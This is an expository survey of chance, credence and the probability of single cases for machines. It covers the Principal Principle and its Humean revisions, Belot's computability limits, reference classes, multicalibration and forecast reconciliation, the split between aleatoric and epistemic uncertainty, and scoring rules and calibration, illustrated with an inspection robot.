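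Matching the chance can still be a standard of success for a credence. The agent with the same-faced coin has made no mistake, but it would do better with a credence equal to the chance, so it should be willing to give something up to look at the coin. Following the Principle does not guarantee success either. The robot that is certain the chance of failure is 0.05 follows the Principle by having a credence of 0.05 in failure, even if the chance is actually 0.2.

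The Principle does link knowing the chance to having the right credence. If a machine gives credence 1 − ε to the true chance, its credence in the event is within ε of that chance, because the other possible values also lie between 0 and 1. A machine that is 99% sure of the true chance is therefore within 0.01 of the right credence. But a machine can also have the right credence without knowing the chance. If the true chance is 0.2, a robot that divides its credence equally between chances of 0.1 and 0.3 arrives at 0.2 without giving any credence to the true value.

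Beebee and Papineau's agent doesn't know which kind of device she has. The Principle gives her a credence of 0.5 in "heads" whether she applies it to the chance before the machine made the device or averages the two possible present chances. Haddawy's *Time, Chance, and Action*, a paper on a logic for AI planning, derives a similar result for chances alone: the chance of an event now equals the expected value of its chance at any later time. If someone is about to pick at random between a fair coin and one with a 70% chance of heads, and then toss it, the chance of heads is already 60%.

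### Undermining

So far it hasn't mattered what a chance is. But Lewis also defended *Humean supervenience*, the thesis that the whole truth about a world like ours depends on how local qualities are arranged in space and time. On this view, chances depend entirely on patterns in what actually happens. Lewis's "best system" account identifies the laws of chance with the scientific summary of those events that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit.

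Accounts like this can conflict with the Principal Principle. Imagine a world that contains just four coin tosses, and a theory on which the tosses are independent and the chance of heads on each is the proportion of heads among all four. If two of the four land heads, the chance of heads is 1/2, and the chance of four heads is 1/16. But if all four had landed heads, the chance of heads would have been 1. The hypothesis that the chance is 1/2 therefore gives some chance to a series of tosses that would make it false, which is called *undermining*. The Principle requires a credence of 1/16 in four heads, given that the chance of heads is 1/2. But on this theory, a chance of 1/2 means that exactly two of the four tosses land heads, so the credence in four heads, given that chance, must be 0.

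Lewis feared that chance would defeat his whole programme. In 1994 Lewis, in *Humean Supervenience debugged*, and Hall, in work of the same year, replaced the Principle with the *New Principle*. Let T be a hypothesis about the chances and P_T the chances it specifies. Leaving other evidence aside, the New Principle is

Π(A | T) = P_T(A | T).

The agent should adopt the chance of A given that the hypothesis is true, rather than the unconditional chance of A. The chance of four heads, given that exactly two tosses land heads, is 0, so the contradiction disappears. For the event that the first two tosses both land heads, the New Principle gives 1/6 instead of 1/4, because only one of the six ways to place two heads among four tosses begins with both. The correction is usually small, however. In a world with a thousand tosses, half of them heads, the principle gives 0.24975 instead of 0.25.

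However, the New Principle can be very permissive. Belot (2023), in *Unprincipled*, notes that in finite worlds like these an agent can satisfy it while treating every toss as an independent toss of a fair coin. This is because, given the total number of heads, the agent's credences and the theory's chances both make every order equally likely. If the first 900 of the thousand tosses land heads, the agent's credence in heads on the next toss will still be 1/2.

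Some philosophers deny that the original Principle needs replacing. Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, argues that it may not contradict Humean supervenience, and Roberts, in *Undermining Undermined*, defends Humean supervenience without revising our ideas about chance. The problem doesn't arise if chances are propensities, because a coin with a propensity of 1/2 can land heads four times out of four and still have that propensity. It also disappears in some infinite worlds. If the chance of heads is the limiting frequency in an endless series of tosses, a chance of 1/2 gives probability 1 to a limiting frequency of 1/2, and therefore probability 0 to any frequency that would make the chance something else.

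### Can the value of accuracy justify the Principle?

Lewis based the Principle on answers to questions about the coin that he hoped readers would find obviously right. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has tried to derive principles of this kind from the value of having accurate credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) explains that such arguments combine a measure of how good it is to have certain credences with a rule from decision theory, then use a theorem to show that the two together imply the principle.

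Pettigrew measures inaccuracy with a penalty equal to the squared distance from the truth, so the penalty for a credence of c in an event is (1 − c)² if the event happens and c² if it does not. In *chance, credence and circles*, Cariani illustrates the argument with Steph, who is certain that Diana has a 0.4 chance of making a basketball shot but has a credence of 0.9 that she will make it. If Diana makes the shot, 0.9 will have been more accurate than 0.4, so we cannot criticize Steph on the grounds that 0.4 is more accurate whatever happens.

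Pettigrew therefore needs a stronger rule, which he calls Current Chance Dominance. Roughly, it counts credences as irrational if there are alternatives with a lower expected penalty according to *every* set of chances that might be the current one. If the chance is p, the expected penalty for a credence of c is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

When p = 0.4, Steph's credence of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.49, compared with 0.24 for a credence of 0.4, so his credence violates the rule. It would still violate the rule if the chance might also be 0.2, because 0.4 is closer than 0.9 to both possible values. More generally, Pettigrew proves that the rule requires an agent's credences to be a weighted average of the possible sets of chances (or a limit of such averages). Leaving undermining aside, the weights are the agent's own credences about which set is true, which gives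 the expected-chance formula again.

Pettigrew considers penalizing Steph for how far his credence is from the chance, but rejects the idea because he thinks that only closeness to the *truth* makes credences valuable, and that chances summarize the truth and lose information.

Cariani's main worry is that this argument may be circular, in the sense that someone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept Current Chance Dominance. Most Bayesians would tell Steph to minimize his expected penalty as calculated from his own credences. Since his credence in the shot is 0.9, he expects a penalty of 0.09 if he keeps it and 0.34 if he switches to 0.4, so he should keep it. This repeats the earlier dispute between EU_Π and EU_P, with penalties for inaccuracy in place of costs. Pettigrew's rule gives the chances priority whenever all the possible ones agree, and Cariani sees little reason for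 that priority other than a wish to vindicate deference to chance. Pettigrew concedes that the argument will not satisfy anyone not already convinced that we should defer to chance in some way.

Cariani also objects that the rule is too strong. Steph could remove the conflict by becoming less sure that the chance is 0.4, but the rule requires him to prefer the chances to his own credences. Cariani thinks chance-credence principles only require an agent's credences to fit together and should not determine which of them has to change.

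I find the circularity charge convincing as a reply to anyone who hopes to convert a strict subjectivist.

An argument that starts from the chances would not persuade de Finetti, who denied that objective chances exist. It is more useful to people who already agree that chances matter to how good a credence is, because it replaces a vague deference to chance with an exact formula.

### Belot's argument that no machine can comply

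An agent may be unable to follow the Principle even if it tries to. Belot considers worlds that consist of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and theories that reduce the chances in each world to patterns in its sequence. He tests a weak form of the Principal Principle, which says that an agent's credences conditional on a law of chance should match the chances under that law. He also assumes that the agent starts with nonzero credence in every finite string of data.

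The first obstacle is that there can be too many possible laws. An agent's credence given a law is defined only if the agent gives that law a credence above 0. At most 100 rival laws can have a credence of 0.01 or more, at most 1,000 can have 0.001 or more, and so on, so the laws with a credence above 0 must fit in a list, possibly an infinite one. If the chance is the limiting frequency, there is a possible law for every real number between 0 and 1, and no list contains all these numbers. An agent that follows Laplace's rule spreads its credence evenly over them and gives each exact value a credence of 0, so it fails the norm even though it learns frequencies well.

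We could shorten the list by allowing only *computable* laws, whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. There are few enough programs to list, so suitable credences now exist, but Belot shows that no machine can compute them. His proof for deterministic laws uses an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963.

1. Suppose that every computable sequence is a possible law, under which that sequence is certain to occur. A machine that satisfies the norm must then give each of these sequences some credence, say 0.001 for one of them.
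2. If that sequence is the actual one, the data will gradually rule out the alternatives. Once those that still fit the data have a combined initial credence of only 0.00001, the machine's credence that the next digit will follow the sequence is at least 0.001/0.00101, or about 0.99. From some point on, the machine will predict every digit correctly.
3. Now write a program that works out which digit the machine considers more likely to come next, outputs the other one, adds it to the data and repeats. (Belot adjusts the threshold for "more likely" so that there are never ties.)
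4. The machine predicts every digit of this sequence wrongly. But a program produced the sequence, so it is computable, and by step 2 the machine should eventually have predicted it correctly.

The contradiction shows that no such machine exists. Belot proves a similar result for coins with computable biases by showing that a machine with the required credences could be turned into one that learns to predict the binary digits of every computable bias.

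He also considers a weaker norm, which requires only that the agent's forecast of the next digit approach the chance as the data accumulate, with probability 1 under the true law. Laplace's rule meets this standard for frequencies. The results for Belot's five example theories are as follows.

| What fixes the chances | Can any agent satisfy the norm? | Can a computable agent? | Can a computable agent satisfy the weaker norm? |
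|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence, which is certain to occur | no | no | no |
| The same, for computable sequences only | yes | no | no |
| The limiting frequency | no | no | yes |
| The same, for computable frequencies only | yes | no | yes |
| A simple "best system": the sequence itself if computable, otherwise its frequency if computable | yes | no | no |

A defender of the Principle has to reject one of the argument's premises. Giving up the idea that chances reduce to patterns does not obviously help, because Putnam's argument still applies to a machine that gives some credence to each computable sequence being inevitable and then follows the Principle.

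Lewis's position suggests rejecting the premise that a rational agent's credences must be computable. He thought reasonable initial credences give some credence to every consistent theory of chance, however unsystematic, and he did not ask whether anyone could compute them. On this view, the Principle describes an ideal that real agents can only approximate. Belot replies that we would not accept an account of rationality that required people to solve the halting problem, that is, to determine for every program whether it will ever stop. John Earman, among others, disagrees with Belot about computability and rationality.

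An engineer cannot use Lewis's solution, because any machine she builds will be computable. She would do better to reject the premise that the machine must be ready for every computable law. Belot proves that if a single program can generate all the laws under consideration, then a computable agent can satisfy the norm for them, provided that no law gives any chance to its own falsity and at least one law gives every finite string a positive probability. The set of laws to which a learner gives some credence is its *hypothesis class*. Any hypothesis class that a single program can generate leaves out infinitely many computable sequences, and the Principle does not determine which ones to leave out.

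## The true probability of a single case

The Principal Principle is a rule for using information about an event's chance. But machines usually have to judge one patient, one flight or one day, and it is often unclear what the chance is in such a case. In 2013, for example, the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and that the risk differs from woman to woman. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, thinks the figure came from a genetics company's website, which gave risks of up to 87% by the age of 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. That is a statistic about a group, and it leaves open whether Jolie had a risk of her own for it to match.

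### The reference-class problem

Suppose the inspection robot has a record of 2,000 earlier runs and is about to start another with a worn joint and a light load.

| Earlier runs | Number | Failures | Share that failed | Better choice at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 2,000 | 160 | 8% | carry on |
| Worn joint | 200 | 30 | 15% | stop |
| Light load | 100 | 4 | 4% | carry on |
| Worn joint and light load | 3 | 1 | 33% | stop |

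Today's run belongs to all four groups. The robot should stop if the probability of failure is above 0.1, so its choice depends on which group it uses, and nothing in the record shows which one to use. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*.

The robot has too little data to solve this by using every feature it knows about. The last row already rests on only three runs, and if the robot adds the date and the joint's serial number, no earlier run matches. Kim's P, like the true probability in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026), is conditional on all the true facts so far, so it may be 0 or 1. Conditional on a few features, the probability is an average over a group. Each set of features between these extremes gives its own answer.

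### Degrees of belief from statistics

Some AI researchers have tried to write rules for deriving a machine's credences from its statistics. Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, starts by rejecting the division of events into repeatable and unique ones. No particular coin toss can happen twice, but we learn which differences between tosses matter and ignore the rest. Even for a seemingly one-off question, such as whether a friend will be at home tonight, someone who has known him for years has some idea how often he goes to the movies on weeknights. Every event is unique but also belongs to kinds, so Kyburg bases every probability on possibly vague knowledge of proportions within kinds.

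His rule works by elimination. The agent lists the classes it knows the case belongs to, with the proportion in each. It crosses out a class if another class on the list has a different proportion, unless the first class lies inside the second. Any classes that remain have the same proportion, which is the probability. If the robot knows only that 15% of runs with worn joints fail and 4% of runs with light loads do, it crosses out both classes and gets no answer.

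Kyburg therefore lets the agent express its knowledge as intervals, which conflict only if neither contains the other. Standard 95% confidence intervals for the table run from about 0.10 to 0.21 for worn joints, 0.01 to 0.10 for light loads, and 0.01 to 0.91 for the three runs with both. The robot can use only the last interval, so its probability of a failure is between 0.01 and 0.91. This is a fair summary of the evidence, but the robot cannot decide from it whether to stop. If the robot ignored the load, it would use the interval for worn joints and stop.

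Kyburg calls these probabilities objective because two agents with the same evidence must assign the same ones, just as they must agree on what follows from a set of premises. The rule needs no prior probabilities.

*Generating New Beliefs From Old* (Bacchus, Grove and colleagues, 2013) uses the *random-worlds* method, which needs a prior but usually gives a single number. A world is one possible way of assigning the properties in the machine's vocabulary to N individuals. The method treats all worlds as equally likely, then discards those that contradict what the machine knows. The machine's degree of belief in a statement is the limit, as N grows, of the share of remaining worlds in which the statement is true, if that limit exists.

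In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, a birdwatcher knows that 70% of red birds and 10% of other birds are cardinals. If she is sure that a bird is red, the method gives a probability of 0.7 that it is a cardinal. If she only glimpsed it and has a credence of 0.8 that it was red, the probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Bacchus and colleagues describe three ways to extend the method to such uncertain evidence, and prove that the three agree wherever they apply. One way is to represent the credence of 0.8 as a statistic about a small, imagined set of birds "just like" the one she saw, of which 80% are red.

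The weak point is the assumption that all worlds are equally likely, which has the same problem as the principle of indifference. If the vocabulary contains only "red", a bird the machine has no information about is red with probability 1/2. If the vocabulary contains "red", "blue" and "green", and every bird has exactly one of these colours, the probability is 1/3. Two machines with the same observations can have different credences because their programmers chose different words. Bacchus and colleagues say that we can check objective information against the world but cannot easily call a degree of belief correct or incorrect, although it should bear some relation to reality. They do not claim that the results are true.

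### Individual risk

Dawid asks whether any group frequency could be *the* risk for an individual. Suppose Karl is about to sit a Statistics exam, and we know nothing that distinguishes one student or exam from another. We could use his failure rate over all his other exams, the failure rate of all other students in Statistics, or the rate at which he would fail Statistics over a long series of resits. These three rates will usually differ, yet anyone who learned just one of them should adopt it as their credence that Karl will fail, which is how the Principal Principle says credence should respond to chance.

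Dawid challenges the use of the rate over Karl's resits, which looks like the best candidate because information about other students and other exams would not change it. He supposes that each failure dents Karl's confidence and each pass boosts it, and models this with an urn that starts with one red ball (a pass) and one green ball (a fail). After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. In the long run, the share of red draws settles on a value that depends on the luck of the draws and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It would be odd to measure Karl's risk at his first attempt by a number that his later attempts will help to create. For the first draw from the urn, the natural answer is 1/2 because half the balls are red, but Karl's first attempt has no equivalent count.

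Dawid uses "deep" risk for the value the frequency would settle at, if it settled, as we matched people on more and more features. He sees no reason to expect it to settle and little evidence that it does. Such evidence would be hard to collect because the group of matching people shrinks until only one is left. A coin toss might become perfectly predictable if we knew the position and momentum of every molecule involved. Dawid suspects that nobody who talks about deep risk means to include facts that detailed, but then someone has to say which facts count.

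He has more success in the opposite direction, starting with forecasts for individuals and testing them against groups. He fixes an *information base*, the facts that a forecaster may use about each case, and requires the forecasts to be calibrated (to match the observed frequencies) on every subset of cases that can be picked out using only that information. If two forecasters both meet this requirement, their forecasts must get closer and closer to each other as the cases go on. The information base therefore determines the forecasts only in the limit, since finitely many of them can be changed without breaking the requirement. There is also no general method for finding forecasts that meet it.

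On this approach, risk is relative to information. Suppose one forecaster knows only whether it rained on past days, while another also knows the temperature and wind speed, and both meet the requirement for what they know. On days when the first says 40%, the second may say 10% or 90%, but the second's forecasts on those days will average 40% in the long run. A forecast of 40% can therefore be right for the information it uses, even if the weather is deterministic and a forecaster with complete information would say only 0% or 100%.

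If Dawid were asked to assess a prisoner for parole, he would give his own betting probability and invite others to check his past forecasts against outcomes. He would reject the criticism that his forecasts are poor estimates of objective individual risks, because "there are no such things". He also suggests that forecasters may do well to ignore some of what they know. Like the forecasts of the robot that ignores its load, forecasts based on a few simple characteristics are less incisive but easier to match to the frequencies.

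### Is there a distribution behind the data?

Machine-learning theory usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution over features x and outcomes y, so that each x has a true conditional probability P(y | x). In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Robert Williamson (2024) argue that no such distribution exists. They accept the assumption as a useful idealization for roulette wheels and other stable devices, but not for predictions about people. (Robert Williamson is neither of the Williamsons mentioned earlier.)

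One way to define P is as the frequencies in an entire population. Höltgen and Williamson imagine a loan applicant with a very high income and an otherwise excellent profile, which only three people among millions share. If two of the three happen to default, P(default | x) is 2/3. No sensible lender would want to learn that number, because the next such borrower could change it substantially and lenders want patterns that carry over to other people.

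The choice of population also affects individual predictions. Höltgen and Williamson trained models to predict income from US census data, using either the latest year or the latest four years. The models were about equally accurate on the following year's data, yet around 10% of their individual predictions differed by at least 10%. If each person has one true probability, at least one model must be wrong wherever the predictions differ, but overall accuracy doesn't show which.

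An obvious objection is that machines do learn, and that the standard explanation assumes a distribution. In reply, Höltgen and Williamson adapt a classic theorem to a finite population. Suppose we pick l cases for training and leave k others, with k at least as large as l. Let h measure the flexibility of the class of models. As long as l is greater than 2/ε, the share of possible training sets for which some model's error rate on the remaining cases differs by more than ε from its error rate in training is less than

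9 · (2l)ʰ/h! · exp(−ε²l/4).

For large l this is tiny, so nearly all training sets are representative. The theorem only counts sets and makes no mention of probability.

It does not show that our training set is one of the representative ones. If every set were equally likely to be chosen, ours would be representative with high probability, but Höltgen and Williamson describe equal likelihood as an additional assumption. It is also doubtful in practice, because the training cases come from the past and the rest from the future. Their framework therefore replaces an assumption about an unseen distribution with one about how past cases resemble future ones. The new assumption is easier to argue about and test, which is much of what they want. They cite the Austrian employment service, which defended a model for allocating job training by saying that it followed people's "real chances" as far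 as possible. If there are no such chances, the service has to defend its choices of data and features instead.

Forecasts can be useful even if single cases have no true probabilities. *Practical foundations for probability* (Höltgen, 2024) treats probabilities as the outputs of prediction methods and asks when they help with decisions. Suppose the robot forecasts a 0.05 probability of failure for each of 200 runs and carries on every time. At a cost of 100 per failure, it predicts a total cost of 1,000. If 10 runs fail, that total is right, whatever was true of each run. Höltgen proves that predicted and actual totals agree whenever the forecasts add up to the number of events in every set of cases with the same stakes. If this holds for each of two policies, the one with the lower predicted cost will cost less. The proof does not show that any particular method will keep meeting this condition.

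### Forecasts that pass every test in a class

Computer scientists have developed a standard for individual forecasts that does not require them to be close to the true probabilities. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, suppose that Nature gives each individual i a probability pᵢ*, which may be 0 or 1, and that a model gives a forecast p̃ᵢ. (Michael Kim, not Jinsook Kim, is one of the researchers.) A *test* is a program that looks at an individual and an outcome and outputs 1 or 0. The outcome is either the real one, oᵢ*, or one simulated by tossing a coin with probability p̃ᵢ. The forecasts are *outcome indistinguishable*, for a class of tests and a tolerance ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

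| Pr[A(i, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(i, simulated outcome) = 1] | ≤ ε.

For example, suppose a model forecasts 0.08 for every run of the robot, and 10% of runs have a worn joint, of which 15% fail. A test that outputs 1 if the joint is worn and the run fails will do so with probability 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 on real outcomes and 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 on simulated ones. The gap is 0.007, so the model fails the test if ε is 0.005. Tests on very small groups have much less power. The three runs with a worn joint and a light load make up 0.15% of the record. If the group is equally rare in future, a test like this one can't produce a gap above 0.0015, however bad the forecasts for the group are.

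Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of the standard, using the example of a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board may see only patients and their outcomes, see the program's forecast for each patient as well, query the program about other patients, or read its code. When the board sees the forecasts, the standard is essentially equivalent to *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups. Among patients in any listed group who receive a forecast of v, about a fraction v must survive five years. If the board doesn't see the forecasts, the standard only requires the average forecast in each group to be roughly correct.

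An algorithm can build such a model by starting with any forecasts, finding a test in the class that they fail, adjusting them to correct the failure, and repeating. Each adjustment brings the forecasts closer to p* on average, so the process stops after a limited number of rounds. For the two weaker levels, the size of the finished model is at most proportional to s/ε², where s is the size of the tests, no matter how complicated Nature is. The stronger levels can require far larger models. If a well-known counting problem about networks is as hard as computer scientists believe, then for some Natures there is a class of fast tests, able to query the model, that no fast model can pass.

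Forecasts can pass all the tests and still be wrong. Suppose that half of all patients have a true probability of 1 and the rest 0, but no fast program can tell them apart. A forecast of 1/2 for everyone passes every fast test but is wrong by 1/2 about every patient. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection will detect. A richer description of the patients, such as a new blood test, might make the two halves distinguishable, and the adjustments could then start again.

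### Reconciling two models

Multicalibrated models can still disagree about many individuals, so the people affected can reasonably complain. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives a procedure for removing most of the disagreement.

1. Collect the cases on which the models' forecasts differ by more than ε. If these make up less than a share α of the population, stop.
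2. Otherwise, split them into cases where the first model's forecast is higher and cases where it is lower. At least one of these groups contains a share of α/2 or more.
3. In that group the models' average forecasts differ by more than ε, so at least one average must be wrong by at least ε/2. The group is large enough for data to show which.
4. Shift that model's forecasts for the group by the size of its error, then go back to step 1.

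(The full procedure corrects whichever model and group give the greatest improvement.)

If a model's forecasts have an average error of Δ for a group that makes up a share μ of the population, shifting those forecasts to remove the error lowers the model's average squared error by μΔ². This reduction is at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8 in each round, or αε²/16 after allowing for rounding. Squared error cannot fall below 0, so if the models start with average squared errors B₁ and B₂, the procedure takes at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) rounds.

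Suppose two models of the robot assign failure probabilities of 0.05 and 0.25 to the same tenth of all runs, and 20% of these runs fail. The procedure raises the first model's forecasts to 0.20, which lowers its average squared error by 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.00225. The models now differ by only 0.05 on these runs.

The procedure needs a modest amount of data that neither model was trained on. The required number of cases grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²) and does not depend on how complicated the models are. For comparison, the number needed to estimate the average outcome in a single group of size α grows roughly as 1/(αε²).

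Roth and colleagues promise that their procedure will make models agree, but not that the models' forecasts will be true. They compare a world in which the probability of rain is 1/2 every day with one in which God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so that every day's probability is 0 or 1. No record of rainfall could distinguish these worlds. The procedure always moves a model towards the truth on average, but it stops when the models agree. If two models both forecast 0.08 for every run, they agree from the start, so the procedure will never reveal that worn joints fail more often.

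Roth and colleagues can say nothing about the true probability for Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still differ. But because there are few such people, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast favours them.

Höltgen and Williamson object that results like this assume we can keep drawing people from the same distribution, when in practice the people in the data are not the ones whose outcomes we will predict. Roth and colleagues say their guarantee holds even if each person's description includes the position of every molecule in their body. Both claims are right. The mathematics concerns averages over large groups of people, so it holds however detailed the descriptions are, but it guarantees nothing about a person with a unique profile. It also guarantees little about next year's population if that differs from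 this year's.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers often divide a model's uncertainty into an *aleatoric* part, due to randomness in the outcome itself, and an *epistemic* part, due to the model's ignorance, which more data could remove. If θ is the unknown chance of an event, the variance of the outcome (1 or 0) splits as

Π(event)(1 − Π(event)) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ),

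where the average E and the variance Var use the machine's credences about θ. The first term on the right is aleatoric and the second epistemic. Recall the robot with a credence of 0.8 that the chance of a failure is 0.0125 and 0.2 that it is 0.2. Its credence in a failure is 0.05, and its total uncertainty of 0.0475 divides into 0.0419 and 0.0056. A robot that is certain the chance is 0.05 has the same total, but all of it is aleatoric, which is why that robot saw no value in a test.

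The split also explains a mistake about individual risk that Dawid discusses. Critics of risk scores for violent offenders described a card game that a player wins with probability 75%, and calculated that the margin of error for a single deal was 12% to 99%. But the player knows the composition of the deck, so the 75% is not uncertain. He will either win or lose the deal, and a margin of error around 75% doesn't usefully describe that.

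The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is problematic because it depends on what θ is conditional on. Suppose one in five worn joints fails, and the ones that fail are those with a hidden crack. A robot that can see only wear will treat the remaining uncertainty as aleatoric, since more runs of the same kind will not reduce it. Once the robot has a crack detector, that uncertainty turns out to have been ignorance about cracks. Roth and colleagues' two worlds are an extreme case, because the uncertainty about rain is entirely aleatoric in one and entirely epistemic in the other, and no weather record can show which world we are in.

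Even a complete description of the set-up may not determine how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. In Dawid's urn, the credence in red on the first draw is 1/2, so the total uncertainty is 1/4. If θ is the share of red balls now in the urn, all of this is aleatoric. If θ is the long-run share of red draws, the aleatoric part is 1/6 and the epistemic part is 1/12. Both calculations are correct, and both lead to the same bets on the first draw. An engineer can still use the split to decide whether to collect more runs or buy a better sensor, if she first fixes the features and defines θ.

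## Accuracy and calibration: judging probabilities by a finite record

However the engineer defines θ, she can check the robot's credences only against what happens. If the robot's credence in a failure was 0.2 and the joint failed, that does not show the credence was wrong, because events with a probability of 0.2 happen one time in five. A single outcome can refute only a credence of 0 or 1. Strictly speaking, the same is true of any finite record, since a joint with a 0.2 chance of failure could fail a thousand times in a row, but a long record can still make a credence hard to believe.

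### How long a record?

Suppose the chance of a failure is the same on every run, the runs are independent, and the engineer wants to know whether that chance is 0.2 or 0.25. In 100 runs she should expect about 20 failures if it is 0.2 and 25 if it is 0.25. But in both cases the count typically differs from its average by about 4 (its standard deviation). If she chooses 0.25 when she sees 23 or more failures, and 0.2 otherwise, she will be wrong over a quarter of the time.

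More runs help because the gap between the two averages grows in proportion to n, the number of runs, while the standard deviations (0.4√n and 0.433√n) grow only with its square root. For a 5% risk of error in each direction, the averages have to be 1.645 times the sum of the standard deviations apart:

0.05n = 1.645 × (0.4 + 0.433) × √n, which gives n ≈ 750.

The cut-off is then 168 failures. At one run a day, the test takes about two years. Cutting the risk of error to 1% takes about 1,500 runs, and telling 0.2 from 0.21 with a 5% risk of error takes about 17,600.

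These figures depend on the runs being independent. Suppose 100 robots have joints from one batch, and there is a 0.2 chance that the whole batch is defective and every joint will fail. A credence of 0.2 in failure is right for each robot, but the record will show either no failures or 100. The 100 forecasts therefore test the credence no better than a single forecast would.

A robot with a bad record may have been unlucky. *The calibration question* proposes that a subjectivist could well attribute bad experiences to luck, but must balance this against a sense of how inadequate her own knowledge is. Bayesian updating balances the two automatically if the robot has left room for doubt. Suppose the robot gives credence 0.99 to a 0.2 chance of failure and 0.01 to a 0.25 chance, and then sees 250 failures in 1,000 runs. This record is about 1,600 times as probable if the chance is 0.25, so the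 robot's credence in 0.25 rises to about 0.94. A robot that started out certain of 0.2 can only attribute the record to luck, although with a 0.2 chance of failure, fewer than one in 10,000 such records would contain at least 250 failures.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Let r be the forecast, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (y − r)². Pettigrew used this penalty in his argument for the Principal Principle. The *logarithmic score* is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it does not. A forecaster's score on a record is the average penalty over all the forecasts in it.

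The two rules differ most for forecasts near 0 and 1. If a system gives a failure a probability of 0.01 and the failure happens, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. If the forecast was 0.0001, the Brier score barely changes but the logarithmic score doubles to 9.2. If the forecast was 0, the logarithmic score is infinite.

Both rules are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its actual credence. To prove this for the Brier score, let c be the credence and r the report. The expected penalty takes the same form as in Pettigrew's argument, with the credence in place of the chance:

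c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = (r − c)² + c(1 − c).

The last term does not depend on the report, and (r − c)² is 0 when r = c and positive otherwise. Honestly reporting c is therefore the only way to get the best expected score, which makes the rule *strictly* proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that strictly proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful as well as honest.

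Some natural measures of error fail this test. With the absolute error, |y − r|, the expected penalty is c + r(1 − 2c), so a robot with a credence of 0.2 does best by reporting 0. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of a ball drawn at random from an urn that contains one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, an agent with a credence of 1/3 in each colour has a total absolute error of 4/3, while an agent with a credence of 0 in all three has a total error of only 1, even though one of the colours must come up.

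In Pettigrew's version, a forecast r for an event with chance p gets an average score of (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when r equals p. But the engineer cannot calculate the robot's error from its score, because she doesn't know p(1 − p) either. A perfect forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin scores 0.25, while a forecast of 0.12 for an event with a chance of 0.02 scores only about 0.03 on average, even though it is six times too high.

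She can avoid this problem by comparing two forecasters on the same events. The p(1 − p) terms cancel, so the expected difference between their average scores is the difference between their forecasts' squared distances from the chance. The comparison still needs a long record. A robot that always forecasts 0.2 scores better than one that always forecasts 0.25 exactly when fewer than 22.5% of the runs fail, which is almost the same as the test that needed 750 runs.

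Höltgen doubts that scoring rules can help us judge a single prediction. If an event occurs, a proper score quantifies the intuition that 0.6 was a better prediction than 0.4, but so does any other measure of error. He thinks a single prediction means little apart from the method that produced it.

### Calibration on a record

Forecasts are *calibrated* on a record if, for each forecast probability x, the fraction of events given that forecast that occurred is x. This definition doesn't refer to chances, so even someone who denies that chances exist can use it.

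Calibration depends on which cases we group together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers who treat calibration as a goal for credences and compare each credence with the share of truths among "relevantly similar" propositions. They don't claim that one similarity relation is objectively correct, and they treat it as part of the agent's state of mind, along with its credences. One option is to group cases that received the same forecast. The encyclopedia also distinguishes *actual* calibration, which concerns the cases that exist, from *hypothetical* calibration, which concerns the share we would approach if there were more and more cases of the same kind. If a fair coin is tossed only 1,000 times and lands heads 480 times, a credence of 0.48 in heads is actually calibrated, while 0.5 is hypothetically calibrated.

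A finite record shows only actual calibration, which depends partly on luck. If the chance of a failure is 0.2 on each of 100 independent runs, a robot that assigns a probability of 0.2 every time has only about a 10% chance of seeing exactly 20 failures, the number needed for exact calibration. Over seven runs it cannot be exactly calibrated, because a fifth of seven is not a whole number. Engineers therefore look for approximate calibration.

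### Two kinds of day

Suppose the robot's joint is sensitive to heat. Half the days are cool, with a 0.02 chance of failure, and half are hot, with a 0.38 chance. A robot with no thermometer always assigns failure a credence of 0.2. This is the average of the two chances, so the robot is calibrated apart from luck, although its credence never equals the day's chance. It stops for inspection every day, at a cost of 10. A robot whose credence matches each day's chance carries on when it is cool, at an average cost of 2, and stops when it is hot, at a cost of 10, so its average cost is 6 a day.

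The Brier score distinguishes these robots, although calibration does not. The constant forecast has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The informed robot's expected score is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 on cool days and 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.2356 on hot ones, which averages 0.1276.

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that explain such differences. Suppose that a record of N forecasts uses the values r₁, r₂ and so on, that the forecaster gives the value rₖ on nₖ occasions, and that the event happens in a share fₖ of them. Let f be the share of the whole record in which the event happens. Then

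Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(rₖ − fₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

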